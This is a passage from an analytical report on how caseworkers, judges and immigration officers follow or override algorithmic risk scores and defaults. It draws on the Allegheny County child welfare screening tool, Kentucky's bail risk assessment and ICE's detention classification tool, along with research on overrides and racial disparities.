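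Most teams in the experiment already looked at the score, so a requirement to look at it could have changed little. Teams could also disagree with the score without the extra effort of overriding a default or writing down a reason. Still, one team in Douglas County worried that, "because of the score", a supervisor would reverse its decision to screen out a report. Staff who are free to decide may still expect a high score to be held against them later.

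## The Allegheny child welfare score, shown on every report with a default at the extremes

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gives its staff less freedom to ignore a risk score than the Colorado counties do. Since August 2016, its call screeners have had to run the score before anyone decides whether to investigate a report. The software also makes an investigation the default at the highest scores. It originally labeled these investigations "mandatory", but staff declined to carry out almost four in ten of them in the first two years.

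### From the phone call to the decision

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse as the statute defines it, so the score does not affect that decision. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, known as general protective service reports, which cover matters such as neglect, truancy and a parent's drug use. They made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

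The screener questions the caller, lists the people in the household and looks them up in the county's data warehouse. The warehouse links records from 21 sources, including child protection, the county jail and publicly funded mental health and addiction services. One click then produces a score from 1 to 20 for each child, and the screen shows only the highest. In April 2017 about one report in ten had no score, because the county knew too little about the family.

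The screener then recommends dropping the report, investigating it or first sending someone to the home to find out more. A supervisor makes the final decision. Before the tool was introduced, screeners mainly gathered information for supervisors. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says screeners took a larger role in recommending decisions when the tool arrived. The investigators who later visit the family never see the score.

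The first version of the model predicted the chance that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and the chance of another report within two years if it did not. The screen showed the higher score. The model that replaced it in November 2018 predicts only removal, partly because screeners had found that many reports with a high score for re-referral did not seem to need investigating.

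Screeners also asked that the new model consider the current allegation. The county had wanted to leave the allegation to human judgement, but it agreed because the change gave staff more confidence in the score. Given one child who is later removed and one who isn't, the new model ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time, compared with about 70% for its predecessor. The Colorado model also achieves about 76%.

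### What "mandatory" meant

The county set the first cut-off to catch as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse. It later changed the name, the conditions and the display:

| In force | Label on the screen | Condition | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Mandatory screen-in | Removal score of 18 or more | Investigate |
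| From November 2018 | High-risk protocol | Score of 18 or more, and a child under about 16 | Investigate |
| November 2018 to October 2019 | Low-risk protocol | Highest score 10 or less, and all children 12 or older | Do not investigate |
| From October 2019 | Low-risk protocol | Highest score 12 or less, and all children 7 or older | Do not investigate |

The most recent thresholds still applied in April 2024. Under either protocol, the screen shows the label without a number, so staff can't tell an 18 from a 20.

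A supervisor could always decline a "mandatory" investigation by giving a written justification, and the county reviewed these overrides. The word was therefore never accurate, and the county's own documents put it in quotation marks. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that under the low-risk protocol, staff can investigate a family without a supervisor's approval, while *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) describes that decision as a supervisor's override.

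For scores between the two extremes, the county requires staff only to run the tool. A screener who sees a 17 can recommend dropping the report without explaining why the score is wrong. Staff can also run the tool and ignore the score. In a February 2017 survey of call screeners, 72% reported using the score at least occasionally to inform their recommendations, and only 11% said they always did.

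### How often staff follow the default

From December 2016 to November 2018, staff investigated 61% of the reports labelled mandatory and overrode the label on the other 39%. They investigated 47% of other high-scoring reports, 42% of medium-scoring ones and 31% of low-scoring ones. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model".

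Many of the overrides concerned older children with long histories in the child protection system, where staff did not see the new allegations as abuse or neglect. Hospital records confirmed that these children faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. But the screeners may also have had good reason for their decisions, because a neglect investigation is not always the right response when a teenager is in danger of self-harm. The county considered directing such children to other services.

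Later figures show much more agreement. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that in the year from late October 2019, staff investigated 81.9% of the children under the high-risk protocol and 19.5% of those under the low-risk protocol. Staff therefore departed from each default in slightly under a fifth of cases.

The rise from 61% to 82% exaggerates the change in staff behaviour, partly because the two figures measure different things. The county counted reports, while Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted each child separately. They also grouped reports made less than two weeks apart, and counted the group as investigated if staff investigated any report in it. In addition, the county began in July 2019 to require full investigations of most new reports about families with an open case, so staff had no real choice about those.

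The default had also changed. The high-risk protocol left out reports involving only the oldest teenagers, and older children had been a common reason for overrides. The new model also used the caller's allegations as an input. Staff may therefore have agreed more often because the recommendations were closer to what they would have done anyway.

A better comparison applies the later protocol to reports from before the county had any tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince calculated what the children in those reports would have scored and adjusted for differences in age, family history and other factors. Among children who met the conditions for the high-risk protocol, staff would have investigated about 56% without a tool, compared with 77% with it. The tool and the policies around it were therefore associated with about 21 extra investigations per 100 such children, but most of the 77 investigations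 would have happened anyway.

Three years separate the two periods, and the Covid-19 pandemic began during the second, so the adjustment can't remove every other influence. In its 2024 summary of research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives no newer rate, saying only that supervisors override the defaults "regularly". It also cites an early study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory labels, well below the 37% that the county's figures imply for the tool's first full year.

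### Decisions made before anyone ran the score

An override rate also misses the reports that staff have effectively decided on before they see the score. In late 2017, when the screening office was short of people and calls were rising, staff began sorting reports into three piles: those that looked serious, possibly serious and probably not serious. They put off running the tool on the last pile, sometimes for a week or two, and some of those families turned out to have very high scores.

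The Allegheny County Department of Human Services admits it was lucky to discover this, because nobody was monitoring the process and frontline managers had not reported it. It responded with extra support and began tracking how long each report waited for a score. The staff seem to have been trying to cope with the workload, with no particular objection to the tool. But as with a deliberate workaround, the score arrived too late to influence which families got attention first.

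### When the screen showed the wrong score

A software fault produced some incorrect scores until February 2019. The tool sometimes received a zero from the county's databases in place of the true value, so part of a family's history dropped out of the calculation. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and the wrong ones tended to be too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct records in the data warehouse.

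*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* uses this accident to test whether people notice a machine's errors. The researchers recalculated the scores for reports between August 2016 and December 2017, excluding those that staff had to investigate, which left 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch. Screeners' decisions matched the corrected scores better than the displayed ones, the opposite of what would have happened if they had simply followed the number on the screen.

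The difference was clearest when the displayed score was too low. Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and only about 30% of the others. Investigators, who never saw any score, later opened cases for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that range. So the screeners seem to have had good reasons for their choices.

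Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, for 43% of the reports that carried it by mistake, compared with 34% of all reports that carried it. That is better than overriding at random, but 57% of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. For scores below the top of the scale, the researchers found no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates.

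An investigation may have been necessary even if the label was mistaken, because the "correct" score is only what the model would have predicted from accurate data. A family with a correct score of 14, for example, may still need a visit.

It is also unclear whether staff were catching errors, because a screener who read the family's records and ignored the score would produce much the same results as one who noticed that the score was wrong. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. The displayed score apparently had little influence on those decisions.

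Yet after the tool launched, staff investigated 71% of reports that met the conditions for the label, up from 58% before. The researchers attribute the increase to the tool. It may have encouraged screeners to give more weight to family history in general, even when the score for a particular family was wrong.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that staff coped well because they could check the score against the original records, which they had learned to interpret before the tool existed. Even with this access, more than 60% of screeners in the county's survey rarely or never made an additional search when the score was high. Most of them said that they had already looked or that the score used the same data.

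### Screeners who learned the job with the tool

If experience from before the tool protected screeners from bad scores, that protection might disappear as those screeners leave. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, examined this using reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They defined "senior" screeners as those who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and 300 after it. "Junior" screeners had started after the launch and handled at least 300 reports. The researchers adjusted for the displayed score, the details of the report, the time of year and the supervisor.

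Junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than senior screeners' did. Senior screeners also recommended investigation more often when the score and other circumstances were the same. The county never assigned people to learn the job with or without the tool, so the gap could partly reflect who applied in different years or who stayed. It is still what one would expect if people rely more on a tool they have always had.

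Cheng and Chouldechova found that junior screeners relied more on the tool in general, but found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for the faulty scores. This is some reassurance about automation bias, though a small office may have too few cases to show a moderate difference.

High staff turnover could raise agreement with the tool even if no individual changed their behaviour. Suppose senior screeners agree with 60% of recommendations and junior screeners with 80%. An office with eight seniors and two juniors, all with equal caseloads, would agree with 64%. If new juniors replaced six of the seniors, the figure would rise to 76%. A manager who looked only at the totals might wrongly conclude that experienced staff had come to trust the tool.

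### Pressure to agree

Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed the county's call screeners for a study published in 2022. According to a summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners used details of the allegation to work out what was happening in the family and why, which helped them decide whether to rely on the score. Some felt pressure to follow the tool's recommendations. Some were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing and thought the county discounted their feedback about the tool.

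Officially, staff need not fear disagreeing with the score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as designed "to support, not replace, professional judgment". In the 2019 questions and answers, the reply to whether caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score" is that supervisors have full discretion.

But the same document treats more agreement with the model as a goal. It reports that the county was considering "a stronger approach" to get staff to follow the model more often in very high-risk and very low-risk cases. Management also reviewed overrides, and by 2024 the county planned to give screeners individual feedback on those that might improve or weaken their decisions. Such feedback could be useful, particularly since screeners rarely learn what happened to a family. It also confirms that someone is tracking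 their disagreements, as staff who felt watched had suspected.

The interviews can't show how many decisions this pressure changed. An override rate of 39% in the early years suggests that it did not stop supervisors from disagreeing. It may have had more effect on screeners, whose recommendations someone else reviews, but the published rates don't separate screeners from supervisors.

### Whether the tool or the staff reduced racial disparities

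Black people make up about 13% of Allegheny County's population, but about half of the reports concern a Black child. Before the tool was introduced, staff were also more likely to investigate those reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool with reducing the disparity, while Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues credit the staff in their 2022 paper, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*.

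The two conclusions are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with staff before they had it. They explain that the other group compared staff who had the tool with a hypothetical system in which the tool decided alone.

Both can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that staff without a tool would investigate 50% of reports about Black children and 40% of those about white children, a gap of 10 points. Following the tool alone would mean investigating 56% and 38%, a gap of 18 points. Staff using the tool investigate 49% and 42%, a gap of 7 points, which is 3 points smaller than the gap for staff alone and 11 points smaller than the gap for the tool alone.

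Decisions based on the tool's score alone would probably produce a sizeable racial gap. The tool does not use race, but it relies on records, such as criminal justice history, that differ between racial groups. By the end of 2017, 47% of Black children had received a score of 15 or more, compared with 39% of white children.

Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed nearly 80,000 general protective service reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. This gap shrank by 3.3 points after the launch. Among reports with similar characteristics and the same risk score, the gap shrank from 6.4 points to 3.3. The largest reduction, 6 points, was among reports with the highest scores, where the default usually applied. The gap in removals from home within three months also fell by about 1.7 points, although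 this evidence is weaker.

Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein built the tool under contract with the county, as the paper discloses. An evaluation by other researchers reached a similar conclusion about the highest scores. After adjustment, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimate that staff would have investigated 59% of Black children and 52% of white children in the high-risk group before the tool. With it, they investigated 78% of each. The gap closed because the investigation rate rose for both groups, but more for white children. Anyone who thinks many investigations do families more harm than good will consider this a mixed success.

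Across all scores, their adjusted gap fell from 5 points to 3.4, a change small enough to be due to chance. The county's 2024 summary presents it as a 32% reduction without mentioning that chance could explain it. The unadjusted gap doubled, from 6.7 points to 13.5. Unlike the adjusted gap, which compares how staff treat similar reports, it compares how often each group faces an investigation, and it can widen if more Black children have scores that trigger the default. The pandemic, the rule on families with open cases and changes in the reports may also have contributed.

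Cheng and Chouldechova, using different methods, found that staff investigated Black and white children at different rates for most scores, but that other features of the reports, including how often the software fault had affected the score, explained the difference. They found no sign that the pattern depended on a screener's experience.

The comparison by Rittenhouse and colleagues is the relevant one for the choice the county faced in 2016, because nobody proposed to let the tool decide alone. The hypothetical comparison becomes more important if the county makes its defaults harder to override, because each such change leaves staff less able to correct the tool and brings the system closer to one in which the tool decides.

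### What the default adds to the score

Allegheny shows some high scores only as numbers and attaches a default to others, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of the default's effect. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that staff investigated about 52% of children with high scores but no default, about the same as before the tool was introduced. Under the high-risk protocol, which sets the default, the rate rose by 21 percentage points. In Colorado, showing teams a score without a default also left the number of investigations unchanged.

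The children under the protocol also had higher scores, so some of the increase might have occurred without a default. Comparing reports that scored 17 with otherwise similar reports that scored 18 would better separate the effect of the default from the effect of the score. Even so, a sudden jump where the default begins is hard to attribute to the score alone.

The default against investigating seems to have had less effect. Investigations fell by about 7 points under the low-risk protocol and by about 5 points among children with low scores and no default. The difference could easily be due to chance. This default may be easier to override, if Rittenhouse and colleagues are right that doing so needs no supervisor's approval. Staff may also worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

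A similar default had a smaller effect in the early years, when it was labelled "mandatory". Between then and 2019, the county improved the model, hid the numeric score, narrowed the conditions for the default and began monitoring the process more closely. Some senior staff presumably left too. Nobody has measured how much each change contributed to the larger effect. The rule's wording is a poor guide to how strongly it will affect decisions.

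The default appears to have led staff to investigate many more high-scoring children, but there is no clear evidence that supervisors became better at choosing which of them not to investigate. If they had, the children left uninvestigated should have been safer than those left uninvestigated before the tool. Among uninvestigated children who met the conditions for the high-risk protocol, the share removed from home within six months did fall, from 7.1% before the tool to 2.8% with it. But removals also fell by about half among uninvestigated children who had high scores but no default, so much of the decline probably had other causes. The share of uninvestigated high-risk children who were reported again within six months barely changed, from 36.8% to 36.4%.

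## Kentucky bail judges before and after they had to consider the risk score

In Allegheny County the model, the default and the display all changed within a few years, so it is hard to attribute the change in decisions to any one of them. Kentucky's courts come closer to a direct test of optional against compulsory use. The state calculated defendants' risk in exactly the same way from March 2011 to June 2013, but less than three months into that period a new law required judges to consider the risk level, which they could previously do without. Release without money bail also became the default for most defendants.

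The duty to look at the tool and the advice on what to do took effect on the same day, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

### A bail decision by telephone

Bail sets the conditions on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. A judge may accept a promise to return to court or may require money first. Defendants who cannot pay stay in jail without having been convicted. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he did not have, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job. Detention also makes a conviction more likely, because people in jail plead guilty more often.

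Kentucky judges usually decide bail over the phone. A pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviews the defendant, calculates the risk score and calls a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The officer describes the charges and the police account of the incident. The defendant is not on the call, no prosecutor has reviewed the case, and the judge decides within a few minutes. A judge with so little information might rely heavily on the risk level.

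### The points behind the risk level

The tool, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be rearrested. Officials fitted a statistical model to the state's past cases and turned it into a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, the most of any answer, and a past conviction for escape added 3. Several other answers added 2 each, including a previous failure to appear in court, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

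Officers told judges the risk level but not the points. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, and the judge was told "moderate". If the officer also could not verify that the defendant had any means of support, the score was 14 and the judge was told "high". Defendants just above and just below this cutoff are very similar, which makes it useful to researchers.

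### From a prediction to a recommendation

House Bill 463, in force from 8 June 2011, added a recommendation to the risk prediction that Kentucky judges already had. It recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Legislators wanted to cut the cost of the state's growing jail and prison population. Recommending an action requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, whereas a prediction such as "moderate risk" does not specify what the judge should do.

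This policy was much more lenient than the judges had been. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been waiving money bail in only 32%. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release for scores below 4 instead of below 14, which it could have done using the same risk predictions.

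The wording of the law allowed judges who disagreed with the risk assessment tool to find that a defendant was riskier than it indicated. Under Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall order" release on the defendant's own promise, or on a bond that requires no money up front, if the defendant poses a low risk of flight and is not likely to endanger others. For moderate risk, the court must grant the same release but also consider extra conditions, such as satellite monitoring or drug tests. This section did not mention the risk assessment in 2011, though the statutes expressly required courts to consider it by 2014.

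Judges had to give a reason for departing from the default, but Albright explains that a few words to the pretrial officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. Officials can apply that label broadly. The Intercept (2020) describes a man arrested at his home in Hardin County whom the authorities considered a flight risk because he came from Louisville, about an hour's drive away.

Preston (2011), writing for Kentucky's public defenders within days of the law taking effect, expected detention to fall significantly if courts applied the law as written. Preston argued that unless courts were already very lenient, carrying on as before would mean breaking the law or bending it to suit their habits, and urged lawyers to appeal early and often.

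### Less money bail, but few extra releases

Judges changed how they set bail once they had to consider the risk score. Albright examined about 131,000 first bail decisions, leaving out minor offences for which the same law required police to stop making arrests. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. Among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, the rate barely changed.

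However, few additional people got out of jail. Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, was the first to study the law's effects. In a later summary, she and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial, whether or not they had to pay, rose only from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share would have risen to 100%.

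A 15-point rise in lenient bail can produce only a 4-point rise in releases because money bail does not keep everyone in jail. Many of the people judges now excused from paying would probably have paid and been released. Others might have got out a little later anyway, since Kentucky judges can reconsider the bail terms of anyone who has not paid within 24 hours.

The change also wore off. Stevenson and Doleac found that within a couple of years the overall release rate was lower than before the law. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that more than half of the early gain had disappeared by 2016. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Pretrial Bills in 2022 Kentucky General Assembly Are a Mixed Bag* (2022) reports that just 40% of cases in 2018 led to release without financial conditions.

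This decline resembles findings from studies of workplace software, where pressure from superiors had its greatest effect in the first weeks. But Kentucky adopted a different risk assessment in July 2013, and Criminal Legal News reports that legal changes gave judges more leeway to ignore recommendations. Judges may have returned to their old habits, or they may have been responding to looser rules.

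Judges also varied very widely. Some waived money bail for more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and others almost never did. The median judge waived it for 37%, departing from the default about two thirds of the time. Similarly, *Judging Risk* reports that a federal judge found local judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

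### Separating the duty to look from the advice

Albright isolated the effect of the recommendation by comparing defendants just below the high-risk line with those just above it. After the law, a score of 13 points came with a recommendation for release, but a score of 14 did not. Judges gave lenient bail to about 16% of defendants with 14 points, and the rate was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the line.

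Along with the recommendation, the risk label judges heard changed at that line, from "moderate" to "high", and defendants just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both of these differences existed before the law, when the jump was 6.5 points. Subtracting that from the later jump leaves 6.2 points.

Even this figure could be too high. If some judges had not been hearing risk levels before June 2011, part of the 6.2 points would come from their hearing "moderate" or "high" for the first time. Albright used the line between low and moderate risk to help estimate how common this was, because the label changes there but the law recommended lenient bail on both sides.

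| Line | What changes at the line | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | The label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | The label, felony records and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

The jump at the lower line was 80% as large before the law as after it (7.9 ÷ 9.9). If judges who heard the label responded to it the same way in both periods, they must have been using it in about 80% of cases before the law required it.

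Let R be the effect of the recommendation and L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", both in percentage points. In the remaining 20% of cases the law introduced the label as well, so

6.2 = R + 0.2 × L.

L cannot be larger than about 8.1 points, because 80% of it cannot exceed the earlier jump of 6.5 points. R must therefore be between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40% over the 16% of defendants just above the line who received lenient bail. Making the risk level a compulsory part of the call accounts for at most 1.6 points.

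Judges also had to consider the risk level of high-risk defendants, but they had no recommendation to follow in those cases, and bail for these defendants hardly changed. Based on this rough check, requiring judges to look at the tool appears to have had much less effect than recommending what to do with the result.

The 80% figure is the weak point in this calculation. It depends on less than three months of cases from before the law, and the 2-point difference behind it was not statistically significant. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the recommendation's effect anywhere from about zero to 6.2 points.

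Albright's other test avoids this problem. It covers people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero, with no convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. Any judge could tell that they were low risk, so judges learned nothing new from the label "low". The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The recommendation is by far the most likely reason, which makes the first estimate more credible.

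Requiring judges to look at the risk score may have had little effect partly because most already did. The same requirement could have a larger effect in a court where nobody used the tool. Albright's method also cannot measure the effect of hearing a risk level rather than none, because it compares the effects of hearing different labels.

### How a recommendation can take some of the blame

Albright proposes that the recommendation changed the consequences judges would face for a mistake. Purely as information about risk, it should have changed nothing, because most judges already knew the risk level. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone needlessly. Kentucky's judges have to win elections, and Stevenson and Doleac point out that voters may punish them for a mistaken release but not notice a needless detention.

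In a simplified form of Albright's model, the judge waives money bail when

p × M < D.

Here p is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested, and M is the judge's loss if this happens after a lenient decision. D is the judge's expected loss from requiring money bail, which may leave the defendant in jail. The judge will therefore accept a risk of at most D ÷ M.

As an illustration, let D be 1 and M be 10, so that the judge waives money bail whenever the risk of misconduct is below 10%. If the legislature then recommends release, the judge can point to that recommendation if something goes wrong, so M falls to 8 and the judge accepts any risk below 12.5%. A defendant with a 12% risk now goes home without paying, even though the judge's opinion of that defendant hasn't changed, while one with a 15% risk still has to pay.

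Albright's results fit this account and others. A judge might follow the recommendation out of respect for the statute, to avoid the appeals that Preston was urging, or to save the trouble of giving a reason. Each of these motives makes requiring money less attractive to the judge, which raises D. If D rose to 1.25 and M stayed at 10, the threshold would also be 12.5%, and the bail records would look the same.

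The direct evidence that concern about blame influences judges is anecdotal. Albright cites judges in New York who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A prosecutor in Milwaukee faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, and critics noted that the bail had not matched the risk assessment. Stevenson and Doleac report that jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform in New Jersey, where a governor who supported the reform appointed the judges, but the state changed much else at the same time. A better test would be whether judges facing close elections respond more strongly to a recommendation than other judges do.

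Protection from blame also does not explain why the effect faded. The legislature's recommendation should have protected a judge as well in 2015 as in 2011, unless voters stopped accepting it as an excuse or judges stopped believing it would work as one.

### A large effect alongside a high override rate

The threshold model explains how a recommendation could raise lenient bail by half even though judges rejected it so often. Imagine 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants, 31 with a risk below 10%, 15 with a risk between 10% and 12.5%, and 54 with a higher risk. The risks are invented, but the group sizes match Albright's averages.

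Before the law, the judge waives money bail for 31 of the 100 defendants. After it, the judge waives it for 46, an increase of about half. The judge still requires money bail from the other 54, and each of those decisions now counts as an override, a rate of 54%. Before the law, the judge required it from 69 defendants, but none of those decisions counted as an override because there was no recommendation to override.

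The override rate is high because the legislature set its recommendation far from what judges were already doing. If it had recommended release only for scores below 4, judges would have overridden it much less often, but they would also have changed their behaviour much less. An agency that judged its policy by the override rate alone would prefer that version.

Kentucky later tried automatically releasing people arrested for some low-level offences without a bail decision, so release did not depend on judges' agreement. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that this cut the hours that arrested people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The default under House Bill 463 had achieved little, but it covered a different group of defendants, so the two policies' effects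 are not directly comparable.

### Departures for Black and white defendants

Albright reports in slides on the Kentucky research that judges rejected the default lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Criminal Legal News quotes Stevenson on a 2019 study with a similar result, in which judges treated "moderate risk" as reassuring when the defendant was white and as a warning when the defendant was Black.

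Both readings were possible because the "moderate" label covered everyone from 6 to 13 points and judges never learned the exact score. They could often infer a defendant's race from the name and county, and the forms available to them at the time also recorded it.

Part of the gap in overrides between defendants with the same score could reflect differences in the allegations, because judges hear a description of the incident and the score leaves out most of it. The law also may not have created the gap. A judge who had always demanded money bail more often from Black defendants would be recorded as overriding more often for them from June 2011, even though the judge's behavior had not changed.

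A default that judges can easily override could widen a racial gap even while helping both groups. In a hypothetical example, judges accept the recommendation more readily for white defendants, so lenient bail rises from 34% to 52% for them and from 30% to 42% for comparable Black defendants. The gap grows from 4 percentage points to 10. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the adjusted racial gap in investigations closed at the scores where the default applied.

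### Immigration officers who lost a release recommendation

The government made the reverse change in US immigration detention by removing a recommendation for release. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains migrants, has used an automated risk classification tool since 2012. Evans and Koulish obtained the tool's algorithm and concluded in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that enforcement policy shaped its recommendations more than risk did.

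Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the option to recommend release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions shortly before and after the change. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

Officers had been overriding the release recommendation well over half the time before it was removed. As in Kentucky, a recommendation that officials usually rejected still made a large difference to the outcome. Releases were already rare, so the minority of recommendations that officers accepted could account for many of the releases.

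This estimate isolates the effect of the recommendation less well than Albright's, because ICE changed several things at once. It altered how the tool scored flight risk and cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds. After the changes, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman acknowledges that the data cannot separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. Kentucky, by contrast, did not change how it calculated risk when it introduced the recommendation.

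ICE officers also had less freedom than judges to disagree with a tool's recommendations. They often overrode recommendations to release but almost never overrode recommendations to detain, and Hausman knows of no court where judges have been so unwilling to depart from a tool in favour of release. Fear of blame for a bad release could explain the imbalance, but ICE officers also answer to supervisors in a way that judges do not. After the change, officers departed from detention recommendations slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

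## Whether bail judges' overrides improve on the tool

Kentucky judges rejected more than half of the release recommendations they received, but that rate does not measure how many were mistakes. Protecting the power to override improves decisions only if most overrides correct an error.

### What nobody learns about people in jail

Court records show whether a released defendant missed court or was arrested again, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. They don't show what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so researchers can't tell from these records whether a judge jailed dangerous people or harmless ones.

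In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the selective label problem. Judges also act on things the tool cannot take into account, such as a threat described in the police report, so the people they jail may be riskier than their scores suggest. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score.

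A second problem is leniency. As in Kentucky, judges may override the tool often because they accept a different level of risk, even if they agree with all of its predictions.

### Comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, dealt with both problems using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool is a points checklist based on statistics from the city's past cases. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of being arrested again. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 on the arrest score, about 16% of cases, and some form of release for everyone else. Judges receive the recommendation in a written report and can reject it for any reason.

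Judges rejected the tool's advice in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention and 12% of those where it recommended release, or 18% of cases overall. Because the tool seldom recommended detention, the two kinds of override were about equally common. The tool still influenced the judges. Where its advice switched from release to detention, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points.

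These figures are based on what happened to the defendant, which is not always what the judge ordered. If a judge set money bail and the defendant couldn't pay, the researchers counted that as a detention. Some apparent overrides may therefore be cases where the judge was wrong about what the defendant could afford.

To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 20%. The researchers then take the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 12 of those would commit misconduct, the tool's rate is 15%, which is 5 percentage points better than the judge's. A judge who followed the tool's ranking but chose a different cutoff would release the same 80 people as the tool and have the same misconduct rate.

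The 12 is hard to estimate because the judge may have jailed some of the 80 people with the lowest scores. The researchers relied on the court's shift rota, which in effect assigned defendants to judges at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of those defendants the judge released. They then extended the line to the point where a judge would release all of them. Many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the line did not have to extend far for those judges. Without the rota, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool.

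### How the judges did

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, misconduct among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 kept the 90% and 10% figures.

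They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked people at random, but this finding is much less secure. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, or about 13.2 of every 100 defendants. The researchers estimate that releasing everyone would have raised this to 14.7. The 17 jailed would then account for only 1.5 cases of misconduct, a rate of about 9%, so the judges would have been jailing people who were safer than those they released.

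But the estimate of 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point. If the true figure were 16.7%, which is within the usual margin of error, the rate among jailed defendants would be about 21%, and the judges would have been jailing the riskier people. Even if the estimate is right, releasing everyone would lower the rate among released defendants but increase the total amount of misconduct, because more people would be free.

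The 90% figure is more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge had gone, and assumed the best case for judges beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. 95% did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others but changed different results, like the two offices with the same override rate at the start of this report. They differed in how they used information that the tool left out. Both groups used the facts that went into the score, such as past convictions, in almost the same way.

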